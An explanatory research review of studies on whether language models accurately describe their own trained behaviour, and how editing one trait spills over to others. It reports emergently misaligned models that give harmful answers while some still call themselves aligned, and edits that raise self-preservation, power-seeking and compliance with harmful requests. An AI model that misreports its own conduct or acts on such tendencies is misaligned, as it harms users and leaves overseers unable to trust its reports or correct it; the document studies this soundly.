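*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats three of these experiments with open models. In the risk experiment, the model learned to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The researchers then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had it rate its risk predisposition from 0 to 100. In another experiment, the model learned to get a user to say a certain word without saying it first, and the researchers then asked which word it wanted to hear.

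Each model was trained with adapters, small sets of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The table gives the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

| Trained behavior | Small adapter in one layer | Larger adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 |
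| Getting the user to say "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 |

These scores cover only the self-descriptions, so a model that described itself as risk-seeking without taking risks would score just as well. One question also includes the statement that the model's developers have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, which is a strong hint about which behavior to describe. There are no scores for models without this fine-tuning, but a comparison on Qwen suggests that "risk" is not simply its usual answer, since steering it with directions learned from insecure code produced a risk-seeking self-description only 10–11% of the time.

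### One direction for choices and self-descriptions

The success of the small adapter suggests how training on choices can change a self-description. A layer normally turns its input x into Wx. The small adapter adds a second term:

h = Wx + c(a · x)b.

Here a and b are lists of numbers learned in training and c is a constant. The addition always lies along b, and the input affects only its size, through a · x. Training such an adapter therefore amounts to learning a steering direction whose strength depends on the text.

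Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices, using an adapter that could add vectors in up to 64 independent directions at one layer. They found that the vectors it added were almost parallel, whether the model was reading a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed vector instead of an adapter changed the model's self-descriptions at least as much. For the model trained on safe choices, the words closest to the adapter's direction included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce".

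Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a general representation of risk or caution, which it uses in many tasks. On their account, training on choices shifts the model's activations toward that representation, which also changes how it describes itself. The model does not need to examine its own decision-making for this to happen. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that such self-descriptions require privileged access to the model's internals.

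A model with that access should also be able to report a more complicated policy. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The models followed this policy almost perfectly on new examples, but they reported the trigger less accurately than the original model did. Betley and colleagues had better results on this task, so the failure may depend on the model or the training. Still, the failure fits the simpler account, because a push toward the concept of risk would not help a model report that its risk-taking is conditional.

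The steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since steering a model along directions built from its own card choices barely changed its self-report. This may be because the directions came from a single game, where bold choices and favorable boards go together. In training on many different scenarios, risk is the main thing the chosen options have in common.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

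A model asked whether it prefers risk or safety has only two plausible answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test by asking for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher value of

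U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where each x is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

As an example with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.2 is worth 40 − 8 = 32 to him, and one with values of 0.7 and 0.9 is worth 56 − 36 = 20. He chooses the first condo, which is smaller and has a lower ceiling. The model receives 50 such choices per character but never the weights. A character is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

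Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and compared them with the weights it reported in separate conversations. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, they asked the original models the same questions, and those answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result. GPT-4o's reports still left about 70% of the variation in its weights unexplained. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters left out of that training.

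The result depends on the model's size and how long it trains. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned the choices, with correlations of about 0.9 between their weights and the target weights, but only the largest began to report its weights accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their choices, so they were a worse guide to those choices than guessing.

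In a separate run with the largest model, accurate reports appeared long after the behavior.

| Training step | Correlation of choices with target weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The later model chose only slightly better but described its choices far more accurately. Atkinson and colleagues attribute the difference to the preferences moving to earlier layers between the two steps, perhaps early enough for the parts of the model that produce descriptions to use them. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

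They also compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose almost equally well, but only one reported accurately. In the accurate models, the parts of the adapter that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting (average cosine 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate models). This is better evidence of a shared cause than matching answers alone. But all 64 models come from the same two checkpoints, so the measure needs testing on models with other training histories.

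### Harmful conduct, before and after retraining

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated topics. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether such models also describe themselves as harmful. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained each model on correct answers or secure code.

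To measure behavior, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated ten responses to each prompt, and only the worst counted. For the self-reports, the models chose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", rated statements about themselves, and placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10. In an indirect version, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers scored the language of the reply.

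The table shows both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, before the harmful training, after it, and after retraining. The self-ratings are for the harmless–harmful pair.

| Model and training data | Harmful conduct | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
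| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

Every model became more harmful after the harmful training and described itself as more harmful. Across the 15 versions (three originals, six harmful and six retrained), the rank correlation between conduct and self-rating was 0.79. The correlation was higher, at 0.90, between conduct and what the models said they would do in hypothetical situations. This fits the finding that, in humans, questions about specific acts predict behavior better than questions about general traits.

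The self-ratings are less useful for checking whether retraining worked. In the nano model trained on trivia, retraining reversed about 20% of the increase in harmful conduct but 81% of the increase in self-rated harmfulness. A developer who relied only on the self-ratings would have thought the problem was mostly solved. In the mini model trained on code, conduct improved while the self-rating got slightly worse. Among the six retrained models, the rank correlation calculated from these scores is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models.

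### Harmful models that choose the "aligned" description

A follow-up that shares an author found models whose self-descriptions contradict their behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked it 150 times which one it resembled more. The harm column gives the share of 350 prompts for which at least one of ten responses was harmful.

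| Training data | Harmful responses | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The contrast also appeared when the models had to pick out their own response from a pair. The insecure-code model correctly identified 97% of its harmless responses but only 14% of its harmful ones. The model trained on financial advice identified 99% of its harmful responses but tended to pick the other response when its own was harmless. A smaller check with Llama 3.1 70B found a similar difference between datasets.

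In this experiment, the three models that chose the misaligned description were all harmful, but so were the three that chose the aligned description. Choosing the aligned description therefore did not show that a model was harmless. Graded self-assessments did reveal some of the change in the models that chose the aligned description, which scored 0.28–0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

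Weckauff and colleagues attribute the accurate self-descriptions to the character the model plays. Training on harmful advice makes the model more likely to play a malicious assistant, and such a character would also call itself misaligned. The model can then describe itself accurately without access to its internal states. This account does not explain why training on legal advice produced misaligned conduct without the matching self-description.

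### Why these results fit with weak trait correlations

Fine-tuning produces much larger differences in behavior than researchers normally find between runs of one model, and the questions are close to what the training changed. Suppose that D is how strongly a model favors risky lotteries, and that its answer to a question is

T = gD + e,

where g is how closely the question relates to lotteries and e is noise with a standard deviation of 1. If D has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between answer and behavior is gσ/√(g²σ² + 1). The table compares ordinary variation between runs with an experiment that trains half the models toward risk and half away from it. The values are invented.

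| Question | Ordinary variation (σ = 0.2) | After opposite training (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| About lotteries (g = 1) | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| About a distantly related trait (g = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The question about lotteries is equally sensitive to risk-taking in both columns, so the correlation can be 0.95 after training and still be 0.20 among unedited models. Neither figure measures how well a conscientiousness score would predict behavior.

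When these experiments changed a model's behavior, its self-description often changed too, whereas personas and fine-tuning on questionnaire statements often changed self-description more than behavior.

### Other traits and other behavior

These results don't establish that an unrelated questionnaire trait would change too. The test questions that Bozoukov and colleagues used after the risk training were all about risk, so they don't show whether the model would also rate itself as less conscientious or turn over more cards in the Columbia Card Task. Directions learned from risky choices made Qwen describe its code as insecure in at most 22% of answers, against 82–87% for directions learned from insecure code. This shows how narrow the change in self-description was, though it isn't a failure of self-knowledge, since the model in that case had not been trained to write insecure code.

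Vaugrante and colleagues gave their models a separate questionnaire on moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. They scaled the scores from −0.5, the original models' side of each value, to 0.5, the opposite side. Training on wrong trivia moved the average from −0.17 to 0.09, as one might expect of models that had become harmful. Training on insecure code moved it to −0.29, further toward the original side, although those models had also become more harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous items. The full-size model's six scores ranged from −0.50 to 0.23 before the code training but only from −0.47 to −0.29 after it, so response bias may also have changed.

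An accurate self-report may also add little to what the training data already show. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) distinguishes narrow reports, such as a model stating that it can say the moon is made of cheese, from broad ones, such as "I give false information". Only a broad report would help an auditor forecast behavior outside the training examples. In three settings where narrow training produced a broader behavior, models trained on the behavior alone gave no correct reports of either kind. Forecasts made before training are also weak. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* by Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), models predicted the direction of their own spillover with about 60% accuracy.

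## Measured spillover from changing one trait

The models that predicted their own spillover so weakly came from a larger experiment. Hunter and colleagues raised one of 24 traits in a model, scored the edited model on the other 23, and repeated this for every trait. This let them test whether human trait correlations predict what else an edit changes.

### From judged answers to a spillover score

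The 24 traits include agreeableness, neuroticism and honesty-humility, along with tendencies that matter for AI safety, such as power-seeking, self-preservation and claiming to be sentient. The three models are Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Hunter and colleagues used up to four methods to raise each trait.

| Edit | How it raises the trait |
|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to show the trait |
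| Examples in the prompt | Eight questions with answers that express the trait |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on 50 such answers |
| Reinforcement learning | The model writes eight answers to each training question, and training rewards the ones that a judge model scores highest on the trait |

In 24 of the 240 runs, the targeted trait did not rise enough for the run to count. Fine-tuning never raised neuroticism, and it raised agreeableness only in the base model. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a developer makes a finished assistant more agreeable.

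Each edited model answered at least 100 test questions per trait. GPT-5.6-luna, the judge, discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and rated the rest from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues convert each rating s to log-odds,

ℓ(s) = ln[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)],

and define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

S(A→B) = (average ℓ for B after raising A − average ℓ for B before) / σ_B,

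where σ_B is the standard deviation of ℓ over the answers of the original model and all its versions edited by the same method.

Suppose that raising A moves every rating on B from 20 to 40, and that σ_B is 1.5. The log-odds rise by 0.97, from −1.37 to −0.40, so the spillover is 0.97/1.5, or about 0.64. A rise from 90 to 98 would give a spillover of about 1.01, because the same change in rating shifts the log-odds more near the ends of the scale. A large spillover score can therefore reflect a small change in the judge's ratings if they were already near either end.

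The scores form a spillover matrix, with a row for each edited trait and a column for each measured trait. Side effects were common but smaller than the intended effects. In the median successful run, the other traits changed, on average, 27% as much as the target trait.

### Forecasts of fine-tuning spillover

Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured spillovers. The correlation is 1 if the forecast puts all the spillovers in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The table is for supervised fine-tuning.

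| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait on the same model | 0.58 |
| The model's average change over its other fine-tuning runs, ignoring the target | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with no theory to follow | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to raise no trait | 0.34 |
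| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

The forecasts don't all cover the same runs (the base model has no system prompt, for instance), so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.32 is too large to explain this way. A developer could learn more from fine-tuning another model on the same data and measuring the result than from the literature on human personality.

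The human forecast improved to 0.41 for the pairs of traits with the strongest correlations in people, but this figure is based on only 58 trait-and-model combinations. Even if these were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.60, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Few of the human correlations behind the forecast come directly from data. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a document that matched traits to human constructs and listed evidence for 27 of the 276 pairs that the 24 traits form. Claude filled in the rest by assigning each trait loadings on six broad factors, such as empathy and rule-following, and calculating how similar each pair's loadings were. The 0.32 is therefore a test of a language model's reconstruction of human personality from partial evidence. Claude did about equally well when told to use any method or its intuition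 alone, so the human literature added nothing measurable to its existing assumptions.

### Is 0.32 half of the predictable signal?

Hunter and colleagues say the human forecast captures roughly half of the predictable signal, because it correlates with a model's spillover at 0.32, and the three models' spillover matrices correlate with one another at only 0.69. The ratio of those correlations is 46%. But the human forecast accounts for 0.32², or 10%, of the variation in a model's spillover, while another model's matrix accounts for 0.69², or 48%. Measured by shared variation, the human forecast captures about 22% of the predictable signal.

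Even 22% is probably too generous, because another model's matrix is an imperfect forecast too. Suppose that each model's spillovers consist of a pattern common to all three plus deviations of its own. If two models correlate at 0.69, each correlates with the common pattern at √0.69, or 0.83. A perfect forecast of the common pattern would then reach 0.83, and the human forecast would explain (0.32/0.83)², or 15%, of that pattern. (This treats rank correlations as ordinary ones.)

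Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, but the agreement between models also partly makes up for this. If the matrices mostly reflected random variation between training runs, they could not agree at 0.69. Single entries remain uncertain. All three models also trained on the same 50 answers per trait, so some of the agreement may come from peculiarities of those answers and would disappear if another team wrote new ones.

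### Three behavioral factors

To look for groups of traits that change together, Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the 19 traits closest to human personality. They first subtracted each method's average spillover, then treated each model's 73 to 89 edited versions as the respondents. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance.

| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
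|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, care for the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, care for animals 0.59 |
| 3 | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

An edit that made a model more narcissistic than usual also tended to make it more power-seeking. A developer still has to run the edits to find the factors, because the factors summarize measured spillover.

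The same three factors appeared in each model. Hunter and colleagues checked this with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two lists of loadings a and b:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²).

Suppose three traits load on a factor at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in one model and at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 in another. The products of the paired loadings sum to 1.46. Dividing that by 1.475, the square root of the product of the two models' sums of squared loadings, gives a φ of 0.99. If the second model's loadings were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, φ would be only 0.30. Researchers conventionally treat factors as the same when φ is at least 0.85. Each of the three factors reached at least 0.92 in every model when compared with the average of the other two models, whereas 95% of the values from shuffled data were below 0.58. The number of factors is less certain, because Nemotron's data supported four and the ordinary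 fine-tuning runs alone supported only one or two.

These factors don't match the Big Five. Agreeableness and neuroticism, which the Big Five treats as separate traits, load on the same factor with opposite signs. Cooperation is grouped with honesty instead of agreeableness, which looks more like HEXACO, where fairness is part of honesty-humility. But the 19 traits include no direct measure of extraversion, openness or conscientiousness, so the analysis could not have recovered the full Big Five.

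A factor with high congruence replicates, but it may not measure what its name suggests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents a questionnaire about behaviors typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Its five factors had congruences of at least 0.957 between two halves of the data, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their open-ended answers. Hunter and colleagues start from judged answers, so their factors are closer to behavior.

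These results depend on the judge, however. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, ranked a sample of 1,200 answers much as GPT-5.6-luna did (correlation 0.92), but two language models can share a bias, and Hunter and colleagues only spot-checked the ratings against people's. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models and at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same kind of behavior. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

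Most of the answers are also statements rather than actions. For example, a model can write approvingly about gaining power without trying to gain any. Compliance with harmful requests is an exception, because giving the harmful answer is itself the behavior.

### Cooperation training and other failed forecasts

Some of the human forecast's errors were in the direction that matters most for safety. The observed effects below are averages over the three models after supervised fine-tuning.

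| Trait raised | Trait measured | Human forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | Rise | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Care for the user | Rise | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | Fall | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | Fall | +0.62 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | About 0 | −2.2 |
| Honesty-humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
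| Power-seeking | Honesty-humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |

Compliance here means giving usable help to someone who wants to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group. With a σ_B of 1.5, as in the earlier example, an effect of 0.84 would raise a rating from 20 to about 47. Across all the traits Hunter and colleagues measured after cooperation training, the human forecast correlated with the results at −0.44, so a developer would have predicted them better by reversing the forecast.

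Some of these changes may not be specific to cooperation. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on the other traits also raised its compliance with harmful requests, by 0.56 on average, and lowered its care for the user by 0.99. Hunter and colleagues chose cooperation from many edits because its effects were striking, and choosing this way tends to exaggerate effects. However, compliance and punitiveness both rose in all three models.

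Other harmless-looking edits had similar effects. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, training it to favor risk raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65, and training it on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Sentience claims and self-preservation have no obvious human counterparts that could be used to forecast the connection between them. The human forecast did poorly for measured traits that people don't have in a comparable form. Its correlation with spillover onto self-preservation was −0.14, compared with 0.49 to 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence.

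### Drift toward the base model

A forecast that ignores which trait was edited did much better than one based on human correlations. To forecast how raising trait A would change trait B, Hunter and colleagues averaged the changes in B from all the other fine-tuning runs on the same model. They call this average "drift". For example, the forecast for care for the user in Qwen3.5-9B is a fall of about 1, whether the training is meant to raise narcissism or concern for animals.

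One explanation is that any fine-tuning partly undoes the training that made the model an assistant. Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at 0.88 with how its base version's scores differed from its own. Some of this correlation could arise because a model with a very high score has more room to fall than to rise, but it was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues adjusted for the starting score.

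Training Qwen3.5-9B on data designed to raise no particular trait separates drift from the effect of targeting a trait. On the traits with notable drift, this training moved the model in the same direction as targeted training did, but much less.

| Trait | Drift | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Care for the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |

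Drift on these traits was thus about three to five times as large as the effect of neutral training. The choice of target traits probably explains part of the difference. Many of the 24 are undesirable, and models trained toward narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking would be less caring on average even if fine-tuning had no effect of its own.

Undoing the assistant training can't explain all of the drift either. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 24 traits and compared how its activations changed. A direction common to all the edits made up about half the length of the average change, although a base model has no assistant training to undo. This direction may come from a style shared by the training answers. In another early experiment, neutral answers written by Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1-mini moved the traits of Llama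 3.1 8B toward those of the model that wrote them, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. For answers by a Nemotron model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

Drift also complicates the test of human correlations, because they can't predict a change that happens whichever trait is targeted. The drift forecast's correlation of 0.58 means it accounts for about 34% of the variation. If the human forecast is unrelated to drift, removing drift from the measurements would raise the human forecast's correlation from 0.32 to 0.32/√(1 − 0.34), or about 0.39. This is still far below the correlation a developer gets from measuring another model.

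### Effects that run in one direction

Correlations are symmetric, but spillover can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Honesty-humility training lowered narcissism almost exactly as forecast, while narcissism training barely changed honesty-humility. Similarly, raising spitefulness increased compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but raising power-seeking or narcissism hardly affected spitefulness. The human forecast correlated at 0.63 with spillover from spitefulness and at −0.26 with spillover onto it.

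The effect of training one trait on a second trait only weakly predicts the reverse effect under supervised fine-tuning (0.18), but predicts it better under reinforcement learning (0.56), so the asymmetry may depend partly on the training method. With fine-tuning, a developer who makes a model spiteful and sees which harmless traits change can't assume that raising those traits would make it spiteful.

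Activation steering can also have asymmetric effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward about 50 of 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness or refusal, and had a judge score all 67. Between a third and half of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

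A symmetric forecast predicts the same sign in both directions, so it must get one wrong in each of those pairs. It could get both right in all the others, so asymmetry alone would limit its accuracy on signs to 87–91%. Ong, Sim and colleagues found that forecasts from the similarity of steering directions fell well short of what asymmetry allows, explaining at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Comparing the written definitions of the behaviors was nearly useless, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. As in the fine-tuning experiments, measurements of other edits gave the best forecasts. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar behavior gave a rank correlation of about 0.5.

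In their data, a single pattern, ranging from brief to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the steering effects. The largest pattern in the unsteered models' answers explained only about 9–10%. Studying how the behaviors varied together in unsteered answers would therefore have shown little sign of the pattern that dominated the side effects. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects, so longer answers alone don't account for the result.

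Random steering directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. The kind of drift that Hunter and colleagues found therefore seems to come from training, and doesn't automatically follow from disturbing a model.

### The same trait, raised in different ways

Spillover depends on the method as well as the trait. When reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning were used to change the same trait, their side effects correlated at only 0.42. The side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at 0.63 between models, and those of system prompts at 0.83.

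The training signal probably explains some of this. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything about the sample answers, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, while reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers and rewards only the judge's score for the trait. Hunter and colleagues scored the sample answers on every trait and replaced those that differed too much on more than one unintended trait, but they acknowledge that the remaining answers still carry several traits at once. For example, an answer meant to show certainty would almost inevitably be a little less accommodating. The model may therefore have learned part of the measured spillover directly from the sample answers.

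Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, give a small example of how an edit can change more than the intended trait. They built steering directions from pairs of responses to everyday scenarios, such as having six bags of groceries to sort. A direction for low organization made Llama 3.1 8B leave the groceries in their bags, as intended. With a direction built from the final responses, the model wrote that it wasn't in the mood to unpack. With one built from the reasoning behind each choice, it wrote that it liked to stay flexible. Scoring only the choice would have missed this difference between apathy and spontaneity.

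The steering method also affects how closely the results match a theory of human values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses Schwartz's theory, which arranges 20 values in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The paper builds a steering direction for each value and compares the similarities between directions with the distances on the circle. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was as high as 0.51 for directions built from average differences between texts, but at most 0.12 for directions optimized to change the output. Both kinds steered about equally well. The paper reports that methods with a closer match to the circle also had side effects closer to the human pattern. The match was weaker in the instruction-tuned version, where the best method reached 0.33.

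The Persona Selection Model, a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, would explain why human correlations predict spillover. As Hunter and colleagues describe it, a model first learns from its training texts to play many characters, and later training makes some of them more likely. Suppose that 80% of spiteful characters are punitive and only 20% of the others are. Training that raises the share of spiteful characters from 10% to 60% would raise the share of punitive ones from 26% to 56%. Hunter and colleagues consider the theory broadly right but incomplete, because it does not explain why the method of changing a trait matters so much. The theory could perhaps accommodate that result if different methods make different characters likely, but it would predict little until someone specified which characters each method makes likely.

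### Consistent side effects and large ones

Findings from studies that edit a model's Big Five traits seem to conflict on how closely those traits move together. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026), changing extraversion produced a correlation of 0.94 between openness and extraversion, more than twice the human figure of 0.43. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness, although the two traits correlated at 0.60.

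A correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how far they move. Suppose a series of edits raises extraversion from 1 to 5 in one-point steps, and openness rises by 0.1 each time. The two scores have a correlation of 1, but the spillover is only a tenth of the intended change. Little varies apart from the strength of the edit, as in Yeh and colleagues' dictator game, and this also raises the correlation. The correlation of 0.94 therefore doesn't show that the traits are more closely linked in models than in people.

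The signs of the side effects are easier to compare. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered each Big Five trait in 13 models and scored all five traits from the models' answers about how they would respond to described situations. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. No model showed all four of the pairings that Blas and colleagues tested.

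| Pair of traits | Expected relation | Models that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Same direction | 10 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Opposite | 9 of 13 |
| Extraversion and openness | Same direction | 4 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Opposite | 1 of 13 |

Blas and colleagues present this as a departure from human psychology, but their criterion was strict. A model passed only if the sign was right in all four tests, which steered each of the two traits up and down. Four random signs would all be right about 6% of the time, while the models passed in 24 of 52 cases (46%). The signs are probably not independent, since steering a trait up and down often has opposite effects, but even with only two independent signs the chance rate would be 25%. Human correlations therefore seem to predict the direction of some side effects, especially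 those involving agreeableness. They fail for neuroticism and conscientiousness, although the human correlation for that pair is about −0.43.

### Questionnaire correlations from the model itself

Hunter and colleagues used human correlations rather than correlations between a model's own questionnaire scores. A model's own correlations could be a better guide because they come from the model the developer wants to edit, but they could also be a worse one because response bias can make scores on unrelated traits correlate. The mismatch between self-reports and decisions in Yang and colleagues' data suggests that questionnaire correlations could even predict the wrong sign for a spillover effect. But Yang and colleagues' correlations compare unedited models with one another, so they don't show what an edit would do.

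A 2025 study by Kang and colleagues comes close to the missing comparison. According to Abootorabi and colleagues, the study worked out which of a model's values influence which others by combining its questionnaire answers in different roles with changes to its internal features. The resulting networks differed from human ones, and using them to guide steering led to fewer side effects. This suggests that a model's own answers can help predict spillover, but the internal changes may account for some of the improvement.

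Liu and colleagues' scenarios would suit a direct test. They cover 20 narrow patterns of behavior, such as financial risk-taking, modesty and yielding to pressure, each taken from an established questionnaire, so researchers can score the same patterns from self-reports and from choices. The choices gave stable profiles, with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios, and differed from the self-reports by 22.7 percentage points on average. Because the patterns come from human questionnaires and not from the models' behavior, the test would show whether the questionnaires' own categories predict spillover.

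A researcher would first correlate the 20 self-report scores over many runs or personas of one unedited model, using balanced items to limit response bias. They would then edit one pattern at a time, by several methods, and measure the model's choices on the other 19. After subtracting each method's average effect, they would compare the resulting 380 directed effects with the questionnaire correlations. They would also need to test more than one setting, because an edit's side effects may differ between a model choosing for itself and one carrying out a task for someone else. In Liu and colleagues' data, a model's profiles in these two settings correlated at only 0.63.
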